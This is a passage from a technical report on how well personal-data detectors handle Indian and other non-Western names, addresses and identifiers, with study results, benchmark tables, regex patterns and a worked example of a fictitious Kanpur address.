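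Sunita's message to the chatbot combines several of these problems, because it is Hindi in Latin letters with English mixed in. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) presents an NER dataset of about 25,000 mixed Hindi-English sentences in Latin letters, Devanagari or both, with labels for people, places, organisations, dates, hashtags, mentions and emoji. With instructions but no example, GPT-4o had a recall of 60% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%. One worked example raised these figures to 76% and 85%. Such a large jump suggests that some of the earlier errors came from misapplying the labelling scheme, as well as from misreading the sentences. Codeswitch, a toolkit for mixed-language text, reached 83% without an example, but it may have had an advantage. Sheth and colleagues used it to draft their part-of-speech labels, and if they also used it to draft the name labels, the annotators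 were correcting its output. The scores combine all label types, so recall for people's names could be higher or lower.

### How a name-swap test works

Researchers test whether a name itself causes a miss by changing only the name in a sentence. If a detector marks Emily in "My name is Emily" but misses Priya in "My name is Priya", the name made the difference. Repeating this with many sentences and names lets them compare recall between groups of names. The studies below all put names in Latin letters into English text, so they cannot measure the effects of Devanagari, case endings or mixed languages.

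Two of them compare ethnic groups using American lists of names, so they are evidence about minorities in the United States. A detector probably recognizes a Vietnamese name from a list of American mortgage applicants more easily than one from a village register in Vietnam.

### Minority names in the United States

In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) inserted more than 4,000 names into 32 messages from real customer-service chats, such as "the order is under" followed by a name. The names came from mortgage applications, New York birth records and the US Congress. For the first two sources, they assigned a name to an ethnic group if more than 75% of people with that name reported belonging to it. They tested three detectors: Amazon's, Google's and Presidio with a language model for names. The table gives the percentage of names that each detector missed. The mortgage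 names in the first two rows are about equally common in the US population.

| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander, mortgage applicants | 38.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| White, mortgage applicants | 25.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| Black, New York children | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
| White, New York children | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander, Congress | 23.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
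| White or other, Congress | 12.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The first four rows are given names alone, while the members of Congress have full names, which are easier to recognise, and many of the members are famous. Presidio's gap between the two groups of mortgage applicants was not statistically significant. The order of the groups also differed between tools. In a separate comparison of Black, Hispanic and White names, Amazon missed Hispanic names most often, while Google missed White names slightly more often than the others.

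The most-missed Asian names were nearly all two letters long, and several are English words, such as "My", "In" and "Do". Across the datasets, the detectors missed 42% of given names that have another meaning in English and 24% of the rest. Neither length nor meaning fully explained the gap between groups. The message mattered even more than the name, with average miss rates ranging from 6% for the easiest of the 32 messages to 100% for the hardest.

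Mansfield and colleagues summarise the gaps in one number, the average distance of the groups from the overall miss rate:

D = (1/n) × Σ |overall miss rate − miss rate of group g|

where n is the number of groups. For Google and the mortgage applicants, the overall miss rate was 28.6%, so

D = (|28.6 − 51.2| + |28.6 − 18.6|) / 2 = 16.3

With two groups, D is always half the gap between them, so a small D can still mean a considerable difference. Here the gap is 32.6 percentage points.

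Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023, *In the Name of Fairness*) applied the same index to medical text, using recall in place of the miss rate. They made 16 sets of names that differed by gender, ethnic group, popularity and decade, each with 20 first names and 20 surnames. They put the names into 100 templates from hospital discharge records and tested nine systems on the resulting 16,000 notes, which contained 116,160 mentions of names. Recall ranged from 0.63 for spaCy to 0.97 for flair, both popular language-processing libraries. Eight of the nine systems had statistically significant gaps between ethnic groups, with D between 0.006 and 0.045. On average, the systems recognised rare White names more often than moderately common Asian ones.

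The ninth system, a rule-based program called Philter, had a recall of 0.79 for every group, but only 23% of what it marked as names were names. A detector can achieve equal recall across groups by masking far too much text.

The two names with the lowest recall, An Dizon and An Son, both begin with "An", which is also an English article. Xiao and colleagues then compared White, Black and Asian first names that all have English meanings, such as Faith, Prince and Young. The groups still came out in much the same order for most systems, so double meanings explain why detectors miss particular names but not why recall differs between groups.

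An operator in India can learn little from the "Asian" averages in either study. Xiao and colleagues put Zhi, Nguyen, Rajeev and Ahmed in one group. In the mortgage data, Rajesh, Jayesh and Nguyen were among the names the detectors missed least often.

### Names from other countries

Agarwal and colleagues grouped names by country instead. They took the 15 most populous countries and made 20 full names for each from lists of popular first names and surnames. They replaced every person's name in an English news test with one of these names, repeated this for each name, and averaged the results. The table gives BERT's recall, counted in words.

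| Origin of names | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| United States, common names | 99.7 |
| Japan | 99.0 |
| India | 98.8 |
| Bangladesh | 97.8 |
| Egypt | 97.4 |
| Mainland China | 96.7 |
| Pakistan | 95.3 |
| Philippines | 94.7 |
| Taiwan | 92.0 |
| Ethiopia | 90.6 |
| Nigeria | 90.2 |
| United States, difficult names | 88.5 |
| Indonesia | 85.8 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 |

Recall for common Indian names was almost as high as for common American ones, and higher than for the names originally in the test, but it was much lower for Vietnamese and Indonesian names. The "difficult" American set mixes Native American and African American names with names that are also places or words, such as Madison and Brown. BERT missed more of these than of the Nigerian names. Whether a name is Western is therefore a poor predictor of recall. The country figures are rough because each rests on 20 popular names, and results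 for common names from a city like Delhi are weak evidence about rare names from small towns.

The Indian result was worse when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the names of places and organisations as well as those of people. BERT's recall across all types of name fell from 93.3% to 87.8% with Indian replacements and to 81.5% with Vietnamese ones.

*Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (Shan, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) tested recognizers on real text instead of swapping names, using 1,075 English-language news articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. Most errors on people's names were in the articles from Asia, often because a model trained on British news split a name with three parts. In "Yoon Suk-yeol", the name of a South Korean president, it marked the first and last parts as two separate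 people and left out the middle one. A masking program would turn the name into "[NAME] Suk-[NAME]".

### Whether the gap has narrowed

*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It compares 13 detectors on English hospital notes in which American names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers were replaced with ones typical of speakers of Mandarin, Hindi, Bengali, Spanish or French. BERT, ClinicalBERT (a medical version of BERT) and Llama-8B were trained on 1,000 notes with American identifiers. Llama-70B, a much larger language model, was prompted instead. The table gives recall.

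| Detector | American | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Llama-8B | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Presidio | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 for French and 0.90 for Spanish | |

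Presidio's figures count only the types of identifier that it is designed to mask.

Llama-70B had almost no gap, but it also masked too much. Even on notes with American identifiers, only 75% of what it marked was personal data. The smaller models still lost recall on foreign identifiers, and BERT lost about as much on Spanish identifiers as on Hindi. Because Zambare and colleagues changed every type of identifier at once, unfamiliar phone numbers or addresses may have caused part of the loss.

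Rare names are also difficult for large models. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put each name into five short texts in which it could refer to a person or a thing, and gave 12 language models the detection prompt from Rescriber. GPT-5 found 97% of 200 popular American first names but 72% of the rare names. gpt-oss-20B, the model that read the shared chats in *Chatbot Confessions*, found 99% and 84%.

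Later models generally did better. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro found 59% of the rare names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 81%. The test is deliberately hard. In a trial with 204 volunteers, people recognised only about two thirds of a selection of names that models often get wrong. Pham and colleagues did not group the names by country, so their results show a gap between common and rare names, not between Western names and others.

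People with unusual names have good reason to ask a chatbot to keep their name as written, but this request can make a leak more likely. Pham and colleagues also tested the prompts of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising Claude conversations without private details. When the simulated user asked the chatbot to keep a name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the share of summaries that contained the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2% for rare names and stayed at 7.6% for popular ones.

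In one test, one large model therefore detected names of different origins almost equally well, but small detectors trained on American data did not. Comparing these results with those of 2020 to 2023 does not establish a trend, because the texts, names and scoring differ. There is especially little evidence on African and Arabic names. Zambare and colleagues tested no specifically African group and left out Arabic because their software for generating identifiers did not cover it well enough.

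### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a list of names, but it needs constant upkeep. *JRC-Names* (2013) describes a database of 1.18 million people's names, plus about 200,000 variants, that was growing by almost 1,000 forms a day. The database drew on the news, so it probably covers politicians better than people like Sunita. *CRF-based Named Entity Recognition @ICON 2013* (2014) calls building a varied list for Indian languages hard and time-consuming. Using a list also masks ordinary words that double as names. If Asha and Kiran are on it, the Hindi phrase "asha ki kiran" ("a ray of hope") becomes "[NAME] ki [NAME]". An operator could require a cue such as "naam" ("name") nearby before acting on an ambiguous entry, but would miss people who sign a message with "Asha" alone.

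Training data from the right locale lets a model learn from context, but people have to label it. *Survey of Pseudonymization, Abstractive Summarization & Spell Checker for Hindi and Marathi* (Ransing, Dhamaskar and colleagues, 2024) lists HiNER, with more than 100,000 hand-labelled Hindi sentences, and MahaNER, with 25,000 Marathi ones. Mixed Hindi-English needs its own data, such as COMI-LINGUA, by Sheth and colleagues. For its NER part, three annotators each checked about 538,000 words and symbols and corrected 18% of the draft labels. They were paid about $1.64 an hour, so the same work would cost far more in many other countries.

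Local data works best when added to existing training data. Shan and colleagues retrained CoreNLP, an older NER system, on their worldwide news. Its F1 for people's names rose from 0.76 to 0.90 on that news but fell from 0.94 to 0.83 on the original British news. Training on both gave 0.91 on the worldwide news and 0.95 on the British news, and mainly required extra computing time.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, needs less data, but the choice of names matters. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned spaCy on 1,000 clinical texts. With 160 names drawn from all the study's groups, recall rose from 0.62 to 0.95, and precision also rose. With 160 popular American names, recall reached only 0.74, and the gap between common and rare names grew. The varied names did little to reduce differences between ethnic groups, for which spaCy's index fell only from 0.027 to 0.024.

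Zambare and colleagues found that the benefit of training on several groups extends to names from groups outside the training data. When they trained BERT on every group except Hindi, its recall on Hindi identifiers was 0.997, compared with 0.80 after training on American identifiers alone. Precision stayed at 0.98. The identifiers came from a generator with fixed and sometimes small lists, so real names would probably be harder to detect.

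It is still unknown how many labelled examples an operator needs in Hindi. In Uppala's test, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa outperformed Privacy Filter in French, German and Spanish after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The scoring seems to have favoured XLM-RoBERTa, which got credit for overlapping spans while Privacy Filter had to match exactly. The labels also marked only whether a word was personal data, not its type. A detector trained this way can hide Sunita's name but cannot replace it with [NAME]. In English, F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.36 when Uppala asked for 17 types with the same 100 examples.

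Prompting a language model requires no training. The prompt in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), for example, explains that Vietnamese names put the family name first, then the middle name, then the given name. Pham and colleagues added a warning about unusual names and one example to their prompt, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall on rare names from 0.78 to 0.95. The example closely resembled the test, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Every text also used the ambiguous name for a person, so the result does not show how often the same prompt would wrongly mask a mineral or town.

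Large models are also slow. On the hospital notes, Llama-70B processed about 10 words a second and BERT about 2,000. An operator could screen live messages with a small detector fine-tuned on varied names and use the large model only on stored logs, where a delay matters less.

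## Indian addresses, and detectors tested on Indian text

An address has more parts than a name, which is usually two or three words. Detectors often mark all of a name or none of it, but they often find only some parts of an address, and in an Indian address the parts left in the text can be the ones that identify the house.

### How a detector recognises an address

Address detectors usually combine a pattern for streets, a pattern for postcodes and a list or model of place names. Microsoft's *All Physical Addresses* describes roughly this approach in Purview, which uses a dictionary of towns and regions, a dictionary of street words such as "Road" and "Avenue", postcode patterns, and a set of address formats for each country. An address without a postcode or a town can still match, but with less confidence. Purview is designed to ignore general locations without a street, such as "Redmond,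 WA 98052". OpenText's *Entities supported for the country gb* describes a similar rule for British addresses. An address gets the full score if it has a numbered street such as "23 North Road", a known city and a valid postcode, and other forms score lower.

Suppose the chatbot asks Sunita for her full postal address, and she types:

> H.No. 14/B, opp. Durga Mandir, Gulmohar Nagar, Kanpur 208001

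The house and the neighbourhood are fictitious. "Mandir" means temple, and "Nagar" is a common ending for neighbourhood names. The last six digits are a PIN code, the Indian postcode.

A simple street pattern for English addresses looks like this:

> \b\d+ [A-Z][a-z]+ (Street|Road|Avenue)\b

It matches "23 North Road" but nothing in Sunita's address, which has no street name. Adding "Nagar" to the list of street words would not help, because the temple comes between the house number and the neighbourhood.

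The postcode is easier to detect. A pattern for five-digit American ZIP codes misses 208001 because the number has six digits, but an Indian pattern finds it. taoq-ai's *India Detectors*, the documentation of a small open-source detector, lists a six-digit pattern with a confidence of only 0.60. The low figure makes sense, since one-time passwords and sums of money can also have six digits. India uses about 19,000 of the 900,000 six-digit numbers that do not start with 0 as PIN codes, so checking each match against the official list would reject about 98% of such numbers chosen at random. The pattern should also allow a space after the third digit, as many people write "208 001".

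A place-name model will probably find "Kanpur" but may not recognise "Gulmohar Nagar". Durga is a goddess but also a common given name, so the model could mark the temple as a person. It is unlikely to mark the house number, because place-name models learn to label names. Presidio has no address type. Its "location" type covers cities, provinces, countries and natural features such as mountains.

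| Part of the address | English street pattern | PIN code pattern | Place-name model (likely result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.No. 14/B | missed | missed | missed |
| opp. Durga Mandir | missed | missed | missed, or "Durga" marked as a person |
| Gulmohar Nagar | missed | missed | uncertain |
| Kanpur | missed | missed | found |
| 208001 | missed | found | missed |

If the model also misses the neighbourhood, the stored text reads:

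> H.No. 14/B, opp. Durga Mandir, Gulmohar Nagar, [LOCATION] [POSTCODE]

The detector has masked the city and the PIN code, which are the two least precise parts of the address. Kanpur has around three million inhabitants, and an average PIN code covers about 75,000 people. The remaining text gives the neighbourhood, the temple and the door. Anyone who can guess the city, perhaps from an earlier message or the IP address in the log, can find the temple on a map and walk to the house.

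Recall is a poor measure of this kind of failure. A detector that finds four of the five parts has a recall of 0.8 whichever part it misses, but the harm depends on what it misses. "H.No. 14/B" alone does not locate anyone, and neither does "Opp. Durga Mandir", because India has many Durga temples. "Opp. Durga Mandir, Gulmohar Nagar" narrows the search to a few houses even without the number. Complete masking is also rarer than the recall for single parts suggests. If a detector finds each of five parts 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it masks the whole address only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

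An operator can reduce such leaks by masking everything between the first and last sign of an address. The signs could include "H.No.", "opp.", "near", the Hindi phrases "ke peeche" ("behind") and "ke saamne" ("opposite"), a known city and a PIN code. This rule would mask all of Sunita's address. In "Hanuman Mandir ke peeche, Kanpur", from her first message, the Hindi phrase comes after the landmark, so the rule must also mask the few words before such a phrase. But it would also mask the useful part of "Find me a hotel near the railway station, Kanpur". Requiring a phrase such as "my address" would spare the hotel question but miss addresses sent alone in reply to the chatbot's request for one.

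### Which products cover India

Microsoft's list of supported countries for Purview's address detector has 39 entries, including Japan and Brazil but no country in Africa or South Asia. The list may be incomplete, because a roadmap notice from Microsoft (2023) announced seven more countries "such as China and Russia", and neither is on it. Microsoft also offers an address classifier that accepts a landmark followed by a city, but restricts it to columns in tables, so it cannot search a chat message.

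OpenText's product probably has no Indian address type. Its list for India, *Entities supported for the country in*, starts with bank codes, while its list for Britain starts with "address", and both lists seem to be alphabetical. Nightfall, another vendor, trained its street-address detector on data from English-speaking countries and expects a street number, street name, city, state and ZIP code. An address like Sunita's doesn't have that form, even though India has many English speakers.

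Some unfamiliar formats are fairly easy to detect. Most Japanese streets have no names, and an address runs from the largest area to the smallest. The address of Tokyo's metropolitan government is 東京都新宿区西新宿2-8-1, which gives the prefecture, the ward and the district, then section 2, block 8 and building 1. The order is regular and Japan has only 47 prefectures, so a pattern and a list of places can detect many addresses. If a detector marks only the place names, it leaves "2-8-1", and a reader can learn little from that alone.

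Addresses in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, are much harder to detect. People there commonly name a landmark and count blocks from it, as in "de donde fue el cine, 2 cuadras al lago, 1 abajo" ("from where the cinema used to be, two blocks towards the lake, one down", where "down" means west). The phrase contains no street, postcode or proper name, and the cinema may have closed decades ago. A pattern that looks for "cuadras" ("blocks") would also match ordinary directions to a restaurant. A detector needs context from the rest of the conversation to tell whether someone lives there.

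### DIGIPIN, a location code with ten characters

In 2025, India's Department of Posts launched DIGIPIN, a code that can replace the whole description. It developed the code with the engineering university IIT Hyderabad and the space agency's remote sensing centre. A PIN code covers the broad area that one post office serves, according to Free Press Journal's *Forget PIN codes*, while a DIGIPIN marks a square of about 3.8 by 3.8 metres.

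The specification, the Department of Posts' *Digital Postal Index Number (DIGIPIN)* (2025), starts with a 36-by-36-degree square on the map that contains all of India. It divides this square into a four-by-four grid and gives each cell one of 16 symbols: the digits 2 to 9 and the letters C, F, J, K, L, M, P and T. In that order, the symbols spiral anticlockwise from the cell in the second row and third column to the bottom right corner.

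The first character comes from the cell that contains the location. The program then divides that cell in the same way to get the second character, and continues until it has ten. The final cell is 36 / 4¹⁰ degrees wide, or about 0.12 seconds of arc.

The specification's example is Dak Bhawan, the department's headquarters in New Delhi, at 28.622788° north and 77.213033° east. In the first grid, these coordinates fall in the second row from the top and the second column, so the code starts with 3. Within that cell, they fall in the top row and the third column, so the second character is 9. The full code is 39J-49L-L8T4. Anyone can convert a code back to coordinates with the short program the department publishes, without access to a database.

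A DIGIPIN code on a map represents only a location, which is why the specification says that DIGIPIN "respects privacy". But if Sunita gives a code as her home address in a message that also contains her name, the code is personal data. StratNews Global's *DigiPin* likewise says that the danger arises when someone combines a precise location with an identity or health records.

Neither Presidio's list of January 2026 nor taoq-ai's Indian list includes DIGIPIN. An operator could add a pattern:

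> \b[2-9CFJKLMPT]{3}[- ]?[2-9CFJKLMPT]{3}[- ]?[2-9CFJKLMPT]{4}\b

The specification describes no check digit, so a detector has to rely mainly on the pattern. The pattern should match fairly few product codes, since a random string of ten capital letters and digits matches about once in 3,300 times. Phone numbers are a bigger problem, because any ten-digit number without a 0 or 1 matches, including about 13% of Indian mobile numbers when people type them without spaces. Requiring at least one letter removes all of these matches and misses only the one cell in 1,024 whose code is all digits. The detector could also decode each match and check that the point lies in India, which makes up only about a fifth of the grid.

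Each character narrows the location, so an operator can keep only the first few. The first six give a square about one kilometre wide, and the first four give one about 16 kilometres wide. Someone studying regional demand could store 39J-4XX-XXXX, which no reader would mistake for a real code because real codes never contain X. A one-kilometre square hides a person well in central Kanpur, but in the countryside it may contain a single farm. Keeping only the last four characters, as many companies do with card numbers, is risky if the city stays visible, because only a few hundred cells in a city the size of Kanpur would share them.

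### Piiranha, Starpii and Presidio on 17,000 texts

Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, tested three popular open detectors on personal data from India, Britain, the United States and several other countries. The detectors were Piiranha (downloaded more than 300,000 times), Starpii (more than 580,000 times) and Presidio.

The researchers first collected variants of 16 types of data, such as bank account numbers of different lengths, and had language models produce more examples of each. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a text around each example, in one of 20 settings such as healthcare or customer service. Some texts were straightforward, while others were ambiguous, noisy, multilingual or deliberately misleading. The design called for half of the texts to name the type of data, as in "Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011", and half to leave it out, as in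 "Order was delivered to 209011". The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of texts in which the model had failed to include the example, leaving about 17,000.

The table gives the percentage of texts in which each detector marked nothing at all.

| Type of data in the text | Piiranha | Presidio | Starpii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.7 | 1.7 | 84.1 |
| Person's name | 10.1 | 7.4 | 23.0 |
| Name that is also a title, character or similar | 18.0 | 5.9 | 26.2 |
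| Phone number | 33.7 | 2.8 | 77.5 |
| Email address | 2.0 | 1.8 | 22.1 |
| Date of birth | 29.4 | 6.2 | 62.6 |
| National identifier, including Aadhaar | 35.6 | 1.9 | 74.3 |
| Other national identity document | 32.1 | 0.2 | 79.4 |
| Passport number | 47.4 | 1.0 | 77.7 |
| Driving licence number | 5.7 | 0.8 | 78.0 |
| Tax number, including India's PAN | 28.8 | 1.5 | 77.0 |
| National insurance number | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
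| Vehicle registration | 61.4 | 5.7 | 88.2 |
| Bank account number | 30.0 | 5.1 | 76.5 |
| Credit card number | 34.3 | 18.1 | 64.0 |
| UPI payment ID (India) | 4.8 | 1.0 | 26.3 |

Starpii's results are poor partly because its developers trained it to find personal data in program code. An operator who chose it for chat messages because of its high download count would still leak most of this data.

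These figures, including Presidio's high ones, set only an upper limit on recall. Each text contained other personal data besides the example, and marking any of it was enough to keep the text out of the table. Piiranha, for instance, found at most 52.6% of the passport numbers. Presidio has no postcode type, yet it marked something in 98.3% of the postcode texts, so it must have marked other words or given the postcode a wrong label.

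The noisy texts show the same weakness in the measure. When the type of data was named, Piiranha marked nothing in 22% of the straightforward texts but in only 7% of the noisy ones. Typing errors shouldn't make detection easier, so the noisy texts, which imitated emails and social media posts, probably contained more personal data of other kinds for Piiranha to mark.

When straightforward texts left out the name of the data type, the share in which Piiranha marked nothing rose from 22% to 39%, Presidio's from 3% to 12% and Starpii's from 54% to 91%. People often leave it out in chats too, for example by replying "208001" when a support chatbot asks for a PIN code.

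Singh and Narayanan also counted how often a detector found the example but gave it the wrong type. This happened in 67% of cases overall. Presidio's rate was between 82% and 92%, depending on the kind of text, while Piiranha's was mostly between 30% and 52%. For masking, a wrong type is much less serious than a miss. For example, a UPI ID identifies a payment account and looks like "name@okicici", and detectors often mistook it for an email address. The placeholder [EMAIL] hides the ID just as well, though it could confuse a chatbot helping with a failed payment.

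The study gives no results by country. It groups PIN codes with ZIP codes, and Aadhaar numbers with American social security numbers. UPI IDs are the only purely Indian type, and they are unusually easy to detect because they contain an "@". The 16 types also leave out street addresses, even though Piiranha has labels for building numbers, streets and cities. The study doesn't report precision, so readers can't tell how much harmless text Presidio marked as personal data.

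### Hospital records from Lucknow

An older experiment does include Indian addresses, though in medical records. *Generation and De-Identification of Indian Clinical Discharge Summaries using LLMs* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used 99 discharge summaries from a hospital in Lucknow. One annotator labelled the personal data in each summary, and a program then replaced it with invented values. The researchers kept 20 of the summaries for testing.

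PI-RoBERTa, a token classifier for personal data, was trained separately on two public collections of American hospital records, from 2006 and 2014. It reached an F1 of at least 0.96 on records from the same collection it was trained on. On the Indian summaries, it reached 0.41 after training on the 2006 records and 0.80 after training on the 2014 records.

Most of that difference seems to come from dates, where F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.97. Scores for hospital names and contact details stayed poor under both. Location scores were better than one might expect, at 0.71 and 0.80. The summaries are forms with headings such as "Correspond. Address" and "Pin No.", which make an address easier for a model to detect than one in the middle of a sentence.

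Two commercial services also scored low. Amazon's medical detector had an F1 of 0.37 and Google's had 0.47. For locations, they scored 0.20 and 0.22, but these figures are not directly comparable with PI-RoBERTa's because hospital names also counted as locations in this test. Both services mistook "Subramaniam Chowk" ("chowk" means a crossroads or square) and "Yohannan Nagar" for people, and PIN codes for identity numbers. They also marked medical terms such as "bilirubin" as names and missed patient numbers that started with the hospital's abbreviation, CRNO.

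As with Singh and Narayanan's results, some of these errors would not leak anything. A masking program that replaces "Yohannan Nagar" with [NAME] has hidden the neighbourhood, but F1 still counts this as one missed location and one false name. An F1 of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the locations stayed in the text, and the study does not report the share that did.

### What the synthetic records changed

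Ninety-nine summaries were too few to train on, so Singh and colleagues used language models to write more. They gave Google's Gemini an American record as an example, told it to write a summary for an Indian patient, and kept 1,596 of the results. They also gave Llama 3, running on their own computers, one of the 79 Indian summaries outside the test set, and kept 1,043 of the summaries it wrote. The table gives PI-RoBERTa's F1 on the 20 Indian test summaries after training on each set of generated summaries.

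| Training data | All types | Location | Hospital | Contact details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American records, 2006 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| American records, 2014 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Synthetic, from American examples | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, from Indian examples | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Both synthetic sets and American records, 2014 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

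Synthetic records generated by simply asking for Indian patients produced worse results than the real American records from 2014, and their score for locations was less than half as high. Synthetic records based on real Indian examples did almost as well as the 2014 records. But the model trained only on this second set fell to 0.55 on the American records from 2006 and 0.67 on those from 2014. Training on both synthetic sets and both American collections gave 0.97 on all three tests.

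The detector would probably score lower than 0.98 at any other Indian hospital. The examples used to generate the synthetic records came from the same hospital as the test summaries and had the same headings and abbreviations. The same program had also invented the personal data in both. It apparently made some addresses by joining a surname to a word such as "Nagar" or "Chowk". If the original records contained directions like "opposite the Durga temple", the program may have removed them when it replaced the real addresses.

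Part of the improvement in contact details may also come from the labels. The researchers' conversion table puts "Zip" under contact details and "Pin Code" under location, but they write that they counted ZIP codes as locations. A model trained on other labels could have found a postcode and still received no credit.

Prompting a language model directly was not an adequate substitute for the training. Llama 3 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of only 0.11 on the Indian summaries, though it was a small model from 2024 and its result is weak evidence about current ones. Newer work still uses synthetic training data. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a Dutch and an English detector trained only on synthetic medical text. The developers included harmless items that detectors tend to mistake for personal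 data, such as laboratory results and medication names. A similar set for Indian chat could include temples named after gods, six-digit loan amounts and questions about hotels near a station.

### Measuring addresses in live chat

Neither Indian experiment used chat messages. A language model wrote Singh and Narayanan's texts, and the Lucknow records follow a hospital's template. In a real chat, Sunita might give her neighbourhood in one message and the temple three messages later, in Hindi typed with Latin letters. Some of the 17,000 texts are multilingual, but the results are not broken down by language.

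In newer work, Zambare and colleagues tested on hospital notes that included Hindi and Bengali addresses, but their recall figures combine addresses with other identifiers. No published test appears to score Indian addresses separately in real chat messages, so an operator who needs that figure has to measure it.

A useful test could be fairly small. The operator would draw conversations at random from its own logs, because sampling only those where the detector found something would hide the misses. People who know the local languages would mark every home address, and the operator would run the detector. The annotators would then read each masked conversation as a whole and judge whether the remaining text still leads to a house or a small group of houses. They would count "[ADDRESS], Kanpur" as a success and "opp. Durga Mandir, Gulmohar Nagar, [LOCATION]" as a leak, which no standard matching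 rule does. With 200 addresses and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the operator could reject a poor detector but not choose between two good ones.

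## RECAP: patterns combined with a language model in thirteen locales

*An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* presents RECAP, a hybrid detector that the data-labelling company Centific built for 13 locales. A locale is a language as used in one country, so Chinese in China and Chinese in Singapore count separately. RECAP uses patterns for data with a fixed form, such as Aadhaar numbers, and a language model for data that patterns can't recognise, such as rare names and unfamiliar neighbourhoods. A language model can recognise all of these, but it sometimes returns items that aren't personal data or gives an item the wrong type. RECAP needs no training. To add a country, an engineer writes patterns for it and adjusts the prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

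### The three phases

Suppose that Sunita writes to a shop's chatbot:

> Main Sunita Yadav, umar 34. H.No. 14/B, Gulmohar Nagar, Kanpur. Aadhaar 234123412346. 250 rupaye ka refund nahi mila.

She gives her name, age, address and Aadhaar number, and says she hasn't received a refund of 250 rupees. The table shows what RECAP might mark after each phase if its patterns were simple.

| Text | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
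|---|---|---|---|
| Sunita Yadav | name | name | name |
| 34 | age | age | age |
| H.No. 14/B, Gulmohar Nagar, Kanpur | address | address | address |
| 14 | age | age | removed |
| 234123412346 | Aadhaar or bank account number | Aadhaar number | Aadhaar number |
| 250 | card security code | card security code | removed |

In phase 1, RECAP runs the patterns for the locale the operator has declared, here Hindi in India. Some patterns, such as the one for IP addresses, are the same everywhere, while others cover national formats. GPT-4o reads the whole message and returns names, addresses, usernames and passwords. Unlike Presidio, RECAP looks for Aadhaar numbers in Hindi text by default, because each set of patterns belongs to a country. But if an Indian in Dubai writes in Hindi and gives an Emirati identity number, RECAP will search for Indian numbers instead.

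In Phase 2, GPT-4o classifies numbers that match several patterns, such as twelve digits that could be an Aadhaar number or an Indian bank account number. It receives the message, the position of the number and the possible labels, and chooses one label. In this message, the word "Aadhaar" shows which label is correct. A checksum could resolve some of these cases without a model, but the paper doesn't mention checksums.

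Phase 3 removes spans in two steps. First, a program that doesn't use a language model deletes any span that lies inside a longer one with a higher priority, which removes the "14" in Sunita's address. GPT-4o then checks each remaining age and card security code, using the sentence it appears in and the ones before and after. It keeps "34" because "umar" means "age", and rejects "250" because "rupaye" shows it is a sum of money.

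The next table gives the results after each phase, averaged over the 13 locales. The averages appear to be weighted by the number of test texts per locale.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: patterns and GPT-4o | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.511 |
| Phase 2: choice of label | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| Phase 3: removal of spans | 0.729 | 0.605 | 0.657 |

Phase 3 improved precision and left recall almost unchanged on average, but it increased leakage in some locales. In Vietnamese, false alarms fell from 622 to 302, while correct detections fell from 1,059 to 1,020. F1 rose from 0.539 to 0.571, but F2, which gives recall more weight, fell from 0.496 to 0.494, so the phase would not help an operator concerned mainly with leaks in Vietnamese.

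### Results against GPT-4o alone

Experts wrote the test texts and inserted invented personal data. The texts cover finance, travel, healthcare, IT, consumer goods and media, and range from fewer than 21 words to 4,500. There are about 1,500 texts, with between 45 and roughly 150 per locale, and they contain some 13,700 items of personal data. A detected span counted as correct only if it matched the labelled one exactly. For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4o to find all the types of data by itself.

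| Locale | RECAP precision | RECAP recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 0.781 | 0.628 | 0.801 | 0.534 |
| Arabic, UAE | 0.610 | 0.537 | 0.667 | 0.442 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 0.772 | 0.453 | 0.751 | 0.354 |
| Chinese, China | 0.652 | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.549 |
| Chinese, Singapore | 0.753 | 0.762 | 0.799 | 0.603 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.792 | 0.560 | 0.886 | 0.356 |
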